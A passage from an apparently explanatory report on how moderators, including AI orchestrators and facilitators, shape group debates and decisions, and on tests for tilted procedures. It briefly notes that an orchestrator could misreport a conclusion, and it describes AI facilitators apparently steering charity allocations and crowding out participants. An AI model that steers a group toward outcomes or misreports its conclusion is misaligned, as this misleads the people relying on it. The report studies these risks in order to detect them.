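For a group of AI agents, the form of the answer is the easiest of the three to change. An orchestrator that both runs the discussion and writes up the conclusion is in the same position as a São Tomé moderator. Collecting each agent's final answer separately would at least keep the orchestrator from misreporting the result, although the orchestrator could still have influenced those answers.

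### A moderator that wants agreement

A moderator can also have a preference about how a discussion ends without favoring a side. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, tested this by having two copies of gpt-oss-20B debate 100 topics from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each debate lasted five rounds, and both debaters had instructions to be contrarian and to try to persuade. The moderator, also a language model, was either neutral or a "consensus builder" that prompted the debaters to look for common ground.

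Reza measured convergence by turning each debater's final position into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how closely the two lists matched. A score of 1 is the closest possible match. With the neutral moderator, the scores varied widely, and many debates ended between 0.3 and 0.7. With the consensus builder, most scores lay between 0.8 and 0.95, and fewer fell below 0.7. The paper shows both distributions but gives no averages or statistical test of the difference, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

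The moderator could make a difference only because these debaters resisted agreement. In a separate experiment with a neutral moderator, two copies of the small model Llama 3.2 3B, one playing an analyst and the other an ethicist, debated 362 topics. Their average score was already 0.880 after three rounds and rose only to 0.892 after seven. A consensus builder could have added little to that score, much as a moderator at Yale could add little to a 94% majority.

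Debaters can score high without agreeing. Two texts on one topic share much of their vocabulary, so this measure can rate them as similar even when one supports a policy and the other opposes it. One debate in the paper, about whether film critics judge films by ideology, may be an example. Reza presents it as a case of polarisation in which consensus broke down, yet its final score was 0.770, above the 0.7 that the paper treats as a failure elsewhere. The consensus builder's prompts may also have led both debaters to add similar phrases about common ground while keeping their positions.

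Reza found that the debaters reported almost the same confidence under both moderators, about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and concluded that the moderator changed the setting but not how the models reasoned. That is possible, but models' ratings of their own confidence are a poor guide to how they reason. Taken literally, the ratings would mean that the debaters gave up more of their positions without becoming less sure of themselves, which is little evidence that they had weighed better arguments.

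Even real convergence is a gain only if the debaters converge on a good position. In another of Reza's debates, the topic was a racist claim about the decline of American cities. Both debaters moved away from the claim at once and ended with a score of 0.993, and few people would object to that result. But a debate on whether to abolish the agency that screens passengers at US airports ended with a perfect score of 1.000. Reza calls this ideal consensus, although reasonable people disagree about the question and the score does not show whether the debaters overlooked a good argument.

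On factual questions, convergence can remove a useful warning. Suppose two agents disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Someone who reads both answers knows that all 100 need checking. If a consensus builder gets the agents to agree every time, and they settle on the wrong answer half the time, the reader sees 100 unanimous answers, 50 of them false. The three models in the debate about the shaft key also ended up agreeing on the wrong answer. Reza's topics were mostly matters of opinion and the study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show how often a consensus-building moderator causes this harm.

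### What is left for procedure alone

In the Yale experiment, Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned each group one of two speaking rules, in addition to a moderator's script. Some groups had an open discussion. In the others, nobody could speak again until everyone had had a chance to speak once, and the moderator warned that anyone who talked for more than a minute or two would be cut off.

On the first question, the strict rule raised the vote for the less popular long paper by 17 points, regardless of the moderator's script. In the same analysis, a moderator who argued for the long paper raised it by 21 points. The rule favoured no one by name, but it helped the minority option nearly as much as an advocate with three prepared arguments did. It may have encouraged students to speak who would otherwise have let the majority talk, and it also limited how long the majority could speak.

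On the second question, groups with the strict rule again gave the less popular side more support, but by only 8 points, which could easily be chance. Spada and Vreeland suggest that this minority was too small for the rule to help. This is consistent with students' preferences before the discussions, when 15% preferred the long paper and 9% preferred the single final exam. In groups of four or five formed at random, about half would include someone who preferred the long paper, but only about a third would include a supporter of the single exam, and a guaranteed turn can't help a view that nobody in the group holds. The result also comes from one vote in one class, and as with the main finding, the votes may not have been independent.

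However, a 2009 experiment by Farrar and colleagues, cited by Spada and Vreeland, found no robust difference in what participants thought after discussions with passive or active moderators, none of whom expressed an opinion. How active a moderator is may not matter much if the same people end up being heard.

The other studies give no useful estimate of how far control over procedure can move a group. In São Tomé, the moderators' handling of turns and questions could account for all of their influence or none of it. The consensus builder's prompts changed both what the debaters had to address and what they were supposed to achieve. The Tanzanian moderators could encourage one person to speak before another, but their groups did not drift towards their views. This suggests that procedural power does little for a moderator's own side when the moderator is not trying to use it. It doesn't show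 what happens when a moderator does try, for example by repeatedly calling on the same allies. The Supreme Court's telephone hearings come closest to that case, but the research on them measured speaking time, not votes.

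## What happens when an AI moderates a human group?

An AI facilitator can help a group find a correct answer, but it doesn't do so reliably. In one experiment, groups choosing the best of three job candidates succeeded 57% of the time with a facilitator and 33% without one. In another, a facilitator got people to share more facts, but their choices were no better. In a third, which had no correct answer, facilitators did not clearly raise agreement, but they seem to have shifted money from some charities to others. Participants preferred having them. Some large citizens' deliberations use a simpler automated moderator that runs a speaking queue and a clock, and opinions there appear to change about as much as they do with human moderators.

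### When to speak

The facilitator in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues had to judge when to step in. Every ten seconds, the system checked the chat for new messages from participants. If there were any, GPT-5 read the conversation and scored three possible messages from 0 to 100 by how much each would help at that moment.

| Possible message | The score rises when | The score falls when |
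|---|---|---|
| Summary | People discuss several things at once, repeat points or ask what they have covered | The discussion is about one clear issue |
| Nudge to a quiet member | Someone has not spoken in the last eight to ten lines, or has named no specific criterion | Everyone has contributed recently |
| Devil's advocate | All three members agree quickly and nobody objects | People already disagree, or nobody has proposed a candidate |

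Each score also fell if the discussion had only just begun or if the facilitator had recently sent the same kind of message. The facilitator spoke only if the highest score was above 70. The scoring guide described 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so a moderate need never led to a message. GPT-5 then wrote the message in a second call, with a limit of 75 words.

The moderator sent only the highest-scoring message. If a nudge to a quiet member scored 75 and a devil's advocate message scored 85, for example, the group would receive the challenge to its favourite candidate, and the nudge would have to wait for a later check. The rule determines which problem the moderator addresses first, as well as how often it interrupts.

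Córdova and colleagues chose the threshold after pilot conversations, looking for one that kept the facilitator from interrupting productive exchanges or overlooking silent members. They did not test other thresholds in the experiment, so nobody knows whether 70 works better than 60 or a simple timer.

### Better hiring decisions

The experiment had 46 groups in each of three conditions. Without a facilitator, 15 groups chose the best candidate. With a facilitator that wrote to the whole group, 26 did. When each member had a separate facilitator whose messages nobody else could see, 26 groups again chose the best candidate. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. If unaided groups succeed about a third of the time, the 95% interval for the success rate with either kind of facilitator is roughly 36% to 75%.

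The facilitator did not have the candidates' ratings, but the shared version had a list of all ten criteria and which member held the private ratings for each. It could therefore detect that nobody had mentioned teaching and identify whom to ask about it. A facilitator in a real hiring meeting rarely has such a list.

Its summaries also did part of the group's task by counting the "exceptional" ratings mentioned so far for each candidate. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so once enough facts were in the chat, they could almost read the answer from a summary.

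But an incomplete count can mislead. The best candidate, A, had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each. If the second member were the only one to have shared private ratings so far, an accurate summary of those and the public ratings would show three for B, two for C and one for A. A facilitator that summarised at that moment would make the wrong candidate look strongest without any error or bias, so the timing of a summary can matter as much as its content.

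Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for the best candidate, while groups without a facilitator revealed 1.7. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not significantly more than groups without a facilitator. Both kinds of facilitated groups sent almost 60% more messages agreeing with a choice and were much more likely to vote unanimously.

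That last difference affects how to read the main result, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Some of the improvement may come from persuading the third member in groups where two had already chosen the best candidate, so a committee that decides by majority might gain less. The researchers also had to exclude 48 groups, about a quarter of the total, mostly because somebody never cast a final vote. They had registered the exclusion rules in advance, but the results still describe only groups whose members all stayed to the end.

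### More facts, the same choices

A similar experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a big sporting event. There were 30 facts, ten about each city, and every member saw about half of them. Across all 30 facts, Eldoron had six more good points than bad, Myloria had two more, and Cragnio had equal numbers of each. But the researchers had distributed the facts so that Myloria looked best to every member.

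Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either a human or GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The human was a sixth recruit with no special training. Both facilitators had the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

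| | No help | Reminder | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts shared favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o shared 2.9 more facts than unaided groups and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. At least some of the extra facts probably came from people who would otherwise have shared none, while the most active members did not share measurably more. None of the differences in the last two rows was statistically significant. With 70 groups per condition, GPT-4o is unlikely to have raised the share of good decisions by more than about six points, far less than the 24 points in the hiring experiment. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the two studies differ.

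The unaided groups show why sharing more facts did not help. In 60% of them, the facts members mentioned already favoured Eldoron, yet only 31% of all unaided groups chose it. The main obstacle was how people used the facts, and a facilitator that collects facts doesn't change that. Alsobay and colleagues found that facts about Myloria, the early favourite, were more closely tied to the final choice than facts about the other cities.

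The humans and the model also facilitated differently. The humans sent an average of nine messages of about nine words each, while GPT-4o sent seven of about 79 words. The model addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans, and almost a quarter of the humans never did so. Strangers may find it awkward to tell someone that the group hasn't heard from them. Participants rated the model better at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. None of the three experiments included a trained facilitator, who would probably have done better than these volunteers.

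### Agreement about charities

The task in the charity experiments had no correct answer. In the larger experiment, Parisi and colleagues had 225 groups of three hold three discussions each, one without a facilitator and two with different versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised, while the other looked for six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and was instructed to stay silent if it was unsure. Members divided the money privately before and after each discussion, and the researchers scored from 0 to 100 how closely their divisions matched.

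The score rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, by 31.8 with the facilitator that summarised and by 26.4 with the one that looked for problems, but the differences were not significant. A facilitator could hardly have added much, because at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement. The payment rule encouraged agreement by giving groups that agreed more a greater say in how the researchers divided a real donation of $7,200. Anyone who cared about a charity therefore had a reason to compromise, with or without a facilitator.

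Even so, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the money when the facilitator looked for problems, and 3.8 points less when it summarised, than in discussions without a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues report a probability below one in a thousand that such differences would arise by chance. If their test counted each participant separately, that probability is too low, because members of a group usually ended with similar allocations. Counting each group only once would raise a probability of exactly one in a thousand to about one in 17. Both facilitators are also compared with the same unaided discussions, so if those discussions happened to be unusually generous to the charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share.

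The transcripts make this kind of steering plausible. In one discussion, a member wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had split everything evenly between the animal charities but offered to change. The facilitator repeated both proposals and asked whether the orphans should get something. The first member then offered to accept the even split. The facilitator presented 50/50/0 as the group's proposal and asked members by name to confirm it. All of them did, within three minutes of the start. The facilitator had raised the orphans' case twice, so it was hardly opposed to funding them. But by the end, anyone who wanted to help the orphans would have had to reopen an agreement.

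In another discussion, GPT-5 mini opened by listing three possible divisions before anybody had suggested one, and two of the three members later replied with the letter of an option. It then kept averaging the members' latest numbers. When one member switched to 50% for a rainforest charity, its proposed share jumped from 13% to 23%. Because members can shift an average by naming extreme figures, this procedure could favour the most stubborn member. The group ran out of time without agreeing.

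Both transcripts come from the smaller experiment, in which the models had only a general instruction to help the group reach consensus. In the larger one, the models were told not to suggest divisions, so menus like GPT-5 mini's are unlikely to explain the loss to the Global Fund for Women. The models could still restate members' proposals.

### Why the results differ

| | Hiring | Host city | Charities |
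|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes, by a rule participants knew | Yes, by the researchers' count of good and bad points | No |
| Starting positions | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate | Everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city | Depended on members' values |
| What the facilitator did | Summaries, nudges, devil's advocate | Summaries and requests to share | Summaries, or questions about problems in the discussion |
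| When it spoke | When a score passed 70 | Every 90 seconds and on request | When the model judged it useful |
| Reward | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote | None beyond the fee | More say over the donation for groups that agreed |
| Talking time | At least 5 minutes, typically 7.7 | 10 minutes | At most 5 minutes |

The starting positions probably explain much of the difference between the first two experiments. In each hiring group, one member's facts pointed to the best candidate, so that member had a reason to argue for that candidate. Nobody in the city groups had a reason to argue for the best city, and about 90% of these groups ended up unanimous, most of them behind a different one. A devil's advocate might have been most useful in the city groups, but GPT-4o had no instruction to challenge an early consensus.

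The hiring groups also knew exactly how to turn facts into a decision. The city groups had to judge whether friendly residents make up for high humidity, and a list of pros and cons doesn't settle that. Money may also have mattered. The hiring bonus was $1.50 on top of a base payment of $2.80, while participants in the city experiment earned the same whatever they chose.

Talking time is a weaker explanation, because the groups that talked longest were the city groups. It may have mattered for the charities, where a facilitator that spoke about once a minute had only a few chances to change anything. Córdova and colleagues suggest that well-timed messages made the difference in their experiment. That is possible, but their facilitator also differed from the GPT-4o facilitator in its model and its use of a devil's advocate. An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same facilitator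 a timer in some groups and the scoring rule in others.

### Feeling included

Participants who preferred one of the charity facilitators often said that it had included everyone. This was the second most common reason for preferring either version. The most common reason was the structure it provided for one version, and the useful questions it asked for the other. Nobody who preferred to talk without a facilitator mentioned inclusion.

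The transcripts show no such improvement. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in the number of turns that the three members took. This variance averaged 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with one that gave summaries and 2.14 with one that looked for problems, and the differences could be due to chance. The version that looked for problems diagnosed uneven participation 277 times in 225 discussions, so a failure to notice the problem does not explain the result. People also took slightly fewer turns with a facilitator, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

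Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be a little strong, because a count of turns measures only part of inclusion. A member who speaks once, and whose point the facilitator then repeats to the others, may have been heard better than one who speaks four times and gets no reply. But the participants' ratings don't show an improvement either. When asked after each discussion whether they had felt heard, they gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. Participants mentioned inclusion when explaining a preference they had already stated, so their comments may reflect what they think a facilitator is for more than what this one did.

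In the city experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o raised the share of groups in which everyone contributed a fact from 39% to 61%, but participants did not feel that they had contributed more. Their ratings were already high without its help. So people can praise a facilitator for inclusion that turn counts don't show, but they can also overlook a real increase in the transcript.

### Private and public messages

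A facilitator can address the whole group or write to one member in private. In the hiring experiment, both approaches led to the same number of correct decisions. Compared with unaided groups, groups with a shared facilitator revealed more private ratings and sent more messages about organising the decision, while groups with private facilitators repeated publicly known facts about half as often, after allowing for how much they talked. But the two approaches did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, so the apparent contrast between them may be chance.

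People rated the shared facilitator higher than the private ones on all eight questions. The difference was clearest on whether they felt they had collaborated with it. Some members with private facilitators disliked that everyone received different messages.

Their unease has some basis. When a facilitator writes publicly, everyone can see which proposal it repeats and whom it challenges, and can object. If it privately gives one member reasons to doubt the leading proposal and gives the others a neutral summary, nobody in the group can see the imbalance. The facilitators in this experiment did not favour any proposal, but a biased one would be harder to catch if it wrote in private.

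In the city experiment, some people appreciated being called on publicly, while others found it disruptive, and one participant felt singled out. A moderator could reasonably compromise by privately reminding people to speak while keeping summaries and challenges public, since a reminder does less to favour one option. None of the three experiments tested that combination.

### Why satisfaction is a poor check

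An organisation that deploys a facilitator will probably ask users whether they liked it, but the charity experiment shows how little it would learn about steering from their answers. In the larger experiment, satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, although one charity apparently lost several points of its share. Each participant saw only one discussion of a given set of charities, so they could not know how it would have ended without the facilitator.

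Participants' ratings can also fail to reflect improvements. In the hiring experiment, participants with and without a facilitator gave similar answers about how well their group had shared information and weighed the options, even though the facilitated groups were right far more often.

People may even prefer a facilitator that leaves them less room to talk. In the smaller charity experiment, participants preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku. Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words in a five-minute discussion, around five times as much as the three people together. Haiku wrote less than half as much as either, and people in its groups said slightly more. Parisi and colleagues point out that developers often train and select models on what users prefer. If they did the same with facilitators, they could unintentionally produce ones that people enjoy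 but that take over the conversation.

### Speaking queues in citizens' deliberations

The most widely used automated moderator makes few judgements of this kind. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe a video platform they built at Stanford University for groups of about 8 to 15 citizens. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. The largest event, about bullying in virtual worlds, involved 7,863 people from 32 countries in 890 rooms, which would have required many human moderators.

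Language models help with tasks such as tracking which arguments people have discussed, but fixed rules control the floor:

| Situation | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Someone asks to speak | Adds them to a queue that everyone can see and gives them up to 45 seconds |
| Someone has an urgent point | Lets them break in for 15 seconds and stops the speaker's clock |
| Nobody speaks for 20 seconds | Prompts everyone to speak |
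| One person is silent for about three minutes | Prompts that person privately |
| Someone wants to move on | Holds a private poll and moves on if more than half of those who respond, and at least two people, agree |
| A topic reaches 120% of its allotted time | Moves on without a vote |

Organisers can change many of these settings. The last topic ends at 100% of its time. When a topic closes, people already in the queue may still speak.

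In a one-hour session, instructions take about five minutes, and writing questions for experts can take another 15. That leaves only 40 minutes, enough for 53 full turns, or about five per person in a group of ten. The queue stops a talkative member from speaking again while others are waiting, but if only three people ever ask to speak, they will share all the time, so the program also needs prompts.

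A queue also delays replies. Someone with four people ahead of them may wait three minutes or more to answer a point, and by then the discussion may have moved on, as it did for the justices in the Supreme Court's telephone hearings. The 15-second interruption could help, but people mostly use it to report sound problems or ask for urgent clarification. The rule for moving on also lets two people in a room of ten close the topic if only three answer the poll.

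The designers also tried a weighted queue that shared time slightly more equally, but they chose the plain queue after early tests showed a preference for it. Everyone could see how the plain queue worked, so a person who was third in line knew it and would notice if the program skipped them. Members of the hiring groups had no comparable way to tell why the facilitator had spoken at one moment and not another.

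The program does influence content in one respect, because some of its prompts mention the argument the group has discussed least, taken from a list the organisers approved beforehand. This draws attention to neglected arguments, but the prompts are only as balanced as the list. A model that chose its own arguments would have more freedom, but whoever runs it would also have more say over what the group considers. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that such a bot can widen a discussion even when people know it is an AI.

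*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports on a 2021 event at which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in 104 groups on the Stanford platform. Their opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, and they rated the platform at least as highly as participants in earlier events had rated human moderators. But the comparison group did not deliberate, so the study can't separate the moderator's effect from the effects of the briefing papers, the experts or the discussion itself.

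In a Finnish trial reported in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on a platform with an automated one. Comparing the Zoom groups with the automated groups largely separates the effect of the moderator from the effect of meeting online. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions, and that a 2025 trial in Nepal, which used an audio-only version of the platform, produced mostly consistent results.

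These results suggest that a queue and a clock can replace a restrained human moderator without much change in the average outcome. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the queue itself, because the human moderators in this format also avoid giving opinions and try to let everyone speak. No group in the Finnish trial talked without a moderator or a time limit.

Using one program everywhere also makes a shared bias harder to find. The same program ran all 104 groups in the American event, so if its rules favoured one kind of argument, such as those that fit into 45 seconds, they did so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The São Tomé study could not detect any influence its moderators had in common for the same reason.

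## How can a tilted procedure be detected and corrected?

A procedure is tilted if it favours one side or option regardless of the merits. A single debate rarely reveals this, but researchers can detect it by repeating debates in the opposite order, assigning moderators at random, or comparing decisions made with and without a moderator. Simple rules can remove much of the tilt, but they reduce accuracy, take more computing time, or leave some cases without a verdict.

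### Swapping the order

Suppose a model judges 200 debates, each once with one side speaking first and once with the other. In 158 of them, the same side wins both times. In the other 42 the verdict changes with the order: whoever speaks first wins both times in 30 debates, and whoever speaks second does in 12. If the judge had no preference for either position, the 42 changes would split about evenly. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, measures how far they depart from an even split:

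(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 18² ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about once in 20 times, and a value of at least 7.7 less than once in 100 times, so this judge almost certainly favours the first speaker. A side wins 9 percentage points more often when it speaks first (18 out of 200), and 21% of the verdicts depend on the speaking order.

It's worth reporting both figures, because a judge can be unstable without favouring a position. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings. The judges decided 15 appeal-court cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of the outcomes. The published percentages imply these counts for four of the judges:

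| Judge | Changed verdicts (of 116) | First party won both times | Second party won both times | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 21 | 3 | 18 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 36 | 27 | 9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 67 | 35 | 32 | 0.1 |

GPT-5-nano changed its verdict more than half the time but hardly favoured either position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed far fewer verdicts, but nearly always towards the second party. Suttle and Lillis did not count this preference as significant (*p* = 0.057), because they tested the first party's win rate across all verdicts, including those that order did not affect. Their test shows a significant preference in seven judges, while McNemar's test, which uses only the changed verdicts, shows one in about twelve. Both tests treat the 116 comparisons as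 independent, although these concern only 15 cases, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the tests suggest.

A swap test also needs a baseline, because some judges change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, using the setting meant to remove randomness. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the test. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, measured this baseline by having four small models compare 100 pairs of answers twice in the same order. No verdict changed, but between 19 and 47 did when the answers were swapped. Suttle and Lillis compared their results with how consistently the judges decided without reading any arguments, which doesn't show how often a judge would change its verdict if it read the same arguments again.

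How researchers read the judge's verdict can also affect the result. To save time, some evaluation software reads only the first token of the judge's reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 comparisons in which the judge did not open with a verdict. Forcing a verdict from the first token made 89.7% of these comparisons depend on the order, compared with 47.5% when the judge was allowed to finish.

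The result of a swap test applies only to the judge and task tested. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's preference between two summaries depended on their order in 329 cases. It chose the second summary in 273 of these and the first in 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model preferred the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions. A moderator therefore can't correct for a known bias by always giving the weaker position to the same side.

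Changing the speaking order in a live debate also changes the arguments, so researchers have to run each order several times to separate its effect from ordinary variation in what the models write. People remember a debate they have already judged, so each order needs its own randomly chosen group of judges. Swapping the order doesn't reveal a tilt that is the same in both orders, such as a question that puts one side on the defensive whenever it speaks.

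### Assigning moderators at random

To detect whether a moderator's questions, interruptions or tone influence outcomes, researchers can assign moderators to groups at random and calculate how much of the variation in outcomes the moderator's identity explains. In São Tomé and Príncipe, it explained over a third of the variation on many questions. This test requires several groups for each moderator, and somebody other than the moderator should record the results.

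Both requirements are easier to meet with AI, because researchers can have ten different orchestrators run a hundred debates each. The large number of debates matters because *m* moderators with no influence on the *n* debates they run will still appear to explain (*m* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1) of the variation on average. With ten moderators, that share is 23% for 40 debates and 0.9% for 1,000. To check whether chance could explain the share they observe, researchers can shuffle the moderators' names among the debates a thousand times and count how often the shuffled data give a share at least as large.

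As in São Tomé, the test can't detect an influence that all the moderators share, such as a tendency among language models to push for compromise. Adding debates with no moderator, where speakers take turns in a fixed order, would help reveal it. The test also doesn't show which of a moderator's powers caused the difference. Researchers could find out by letting the moderator choose only the speakers in some debates and only the questions in others, with a fixed program controlling everything else.

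### Comparing decisions option by option

Comparing groups with and without a moderator can reveal influence that moderators share, but only if researchers look at the results for each option. In the charity experiments, overall agreement did not clearly change, even though one charity's share fell by up to 5.5 points. Accuracy can also stay almost unchanged when one kind of error replaces another. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, playing an advocate, a sceptic and a subject expert, decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The researchers tried all six speaking orders on six sets of claims. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders was four points or less on five of the sets and eight points on the sixth. But panels tended to reject more claims when the sceptic spoke first and accept more when the advocate did.

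This comparison needs groups without a moderator, chosen at random from the same pool, and usually more groups than a test of overall agreement. Parisi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect changes in agreement, not in the share of a single charity. Testing many options also makes a false alarm more likely. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, and if these were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold by luck. Dividing the threshold by 18, to about 0.3%, corrects for this but makes small shifts harder to detect.

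Averages can also hide steering. A facilitator that always favoured the first proposal would raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others, so the average might not change. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of decisions as well as the average.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to choose the speaking order at random for each debate, so that neither side gains from its position over many debates. But the accuracy is then the average across the orders, which is lower than that of the best order. In the teams that Xu and colleagues tested, tossing a coin to decide whether the strong model speaks first or last would give an accuracy of about 67.6%. A moderator who knows which model is stronger could gain about 1.2 points by always letting it speak first. Random order also doesn't make any single debate fair. In the invented example with 200 debates,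 21% of the verdicts would still depend on the toss.

If every agent gives a first answer before reading the others', no speaker can sway the rest before they have taken a position. This takes one extra message per agent and prevents first answers from building on one another. Qian's experiments suggest that the early commitment may also make later rounds less useful.

A moderator can also hide who wrote what. In an ordinary debate, each model sees its own last answer labelled as its own, followed by the answers of the others. In October 2025, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, proposed removing these labels and listing all the answers in random order. They looked at cases in which a model and another copy of it had disagreed, and subtracted how often the model kept its own answer from how often it adopted the other's. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answering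 medical questions, the gap was 0.608 with labels (80.0% minus 19.2%) and 0.024 without them (51.2% minus 48.8%). In their theory,

gap = [(*b*<sub>other</sub> − *b*<sub>own</sub>) + (*w*<sub>other</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>)] ÷ *T*

where *b* is how strongly the model already believed each answer, *w* is the extra weight it gives to an answer because of who wrote it, and *T* is the total weight of its beliefs. Between copies of one model, the differences in belief cancel out on average, so a large gap means that the model is responding to the label.

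Without labels, the Qwen model was 64% less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one, and only 15% less likely to give up a wrong answer for a correct one. Removing labels does not always work this well. On the same medical questions, the gap for a small Llama model went from 0.151 to −0.157, which means it switched from favouring the other's answer to favouring its own.

Even where the method worked well, the teams' accuracy stayed largely the same. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected because hiding names adds no evidence about the right answer. Anonymity likewise changed accuracy by at most one or two points in *More Debate, Same Evidence*. Hiding names may therefore be worth doing for fairness, but a moderator shouldn't expect it to improve the answers.

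Anonymity removes information about which agents are experts. Choi and colleagues looked for this loss by telling some agents to act as a doctor and others as a general assistant. Anonymity reduced agreement with both by a third, so it did not affect the doctor more. But both roles used the same model and were about equally accurate, so there was no real expertise to lose. When agents do differ in expertise, hiding it can make the group perform worse. The hypothetical three-agent team from the theory of herding did better when its weak agents recognised and copied the strong one.

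A stricter remedy is to accept a verdict only if it stays the same when the two sides are swapped. Shaik and colleagues tested this on 534 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong in each. Between 32% and 50% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The verdicts that stayed the same were right 60–69% of the time, while those that changed had initially been right 47–51% of the time. Suppose a judge changes 80 of its 200 verdicts, and was initially right on about half of those 80 and on 65% of the other 120. Without the rule, it would be right on about 118 of the 200, or 59%. With the rule, 78 of the 120 accepted verdicts are right and 42 are wrong. The accepted verdicts are somewhat more reliable, but 40% of the cases remain undecided.

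Undecided cases can create a new tilt if they count as a defeat for the side with the burden of proof, since this favours the other side. Sending them to a person instead raises the cost. The rule also doubles the number of judgments and, in a live debate, the number of debates. Shaik and colleagues found that a judge's internal activity just before its verdict partly predicts whether a swap will change that verdict, so a system might swap only the riskiest cases. They did not test how much this would save, and it requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models don't give outsiders.

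A fixed rule that gives each side equal time, such as a word limit or a chess clock, prevents a moderator from cutting off one side early, but it can't give extra time or words to a side that has more to explain or more accusations to answer.

### Fixed rules or a moderator's discretion

The best argument for fixed rules is that they apply the same way no matter who is winning. A time limit would have applied equally to Chief Justice Roberts's conservative and liberal colleagues. People can also inspect a rule before the debate and notice when somebody breaks it. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on mass online deliberation, gives the biases of human moderators as a reason to study automated ones. The designers of the Stanford platform used fewer kinds of intervention than the technology allows, to keep the moderation neutral and let the groups take ownership of the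 conversation. According to Gelauff and colleagues, such a platform can also record the queue, each prompt to a quiet member and what followed, for auditors to check.

A fixed rule can still be tilted, as when it always calls on the fastest agent. But it errs the same way every time, so testers can find the tilt by changing the rule and rerunning the debates. A moderator that uses its judgment may favour a side only on certain topics or in close cases, which makes the tilt harder to find.

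The best argument for giving a moderator discretion is that a fixed rule applies whether or not more discussion would be useful. Two debaters may be repeating themselves while a third has a good objection that nobody has answered. A moderator that follows the content can end the repetition and ask about the objection, while a fixed rotation gives all three another turn.

Some evidence suggests that giving a moderator discretion improves results, but mainly after training. With Llama 3.1 8B as the debater, the trained moderator in *Meta-Moderator* averaged 57.3%, compared with 53.1% for a fixed rule that waited for the debaters to agree and 52.7% for the same moderator without training. With a small Qwen model as the debater, even the untrained moderator beat the fixed rule, averaging 56.5% to the rule's 53.5%, and training raised the moderator's average to 60.8%.

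That training needed an answer key, because it rewarded the moderator for stopping once a debater had given the correct answer, for continuing if nobody had, and for getting the final answer right. A question such as how to divide money among charities has no answer key, so nobody can train a moderator this way or easily check whether its choices helped. The case for giving a moderator discretion instead of fixed rules is therefore strongest on factual questions and weakest on disputes about values, where a tilt is also hardest to notice.

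It's possible to combine the two by letting the procedure adapt without knowing who is who. In Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, agents first answer alone and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Before each round, the orchestrator decides who will criticise whom. It scores each possible arrangement as

score = α<sub>T</sub>*T* − α<sub>I</sub>*I* − α<sub>L</sub>*L*

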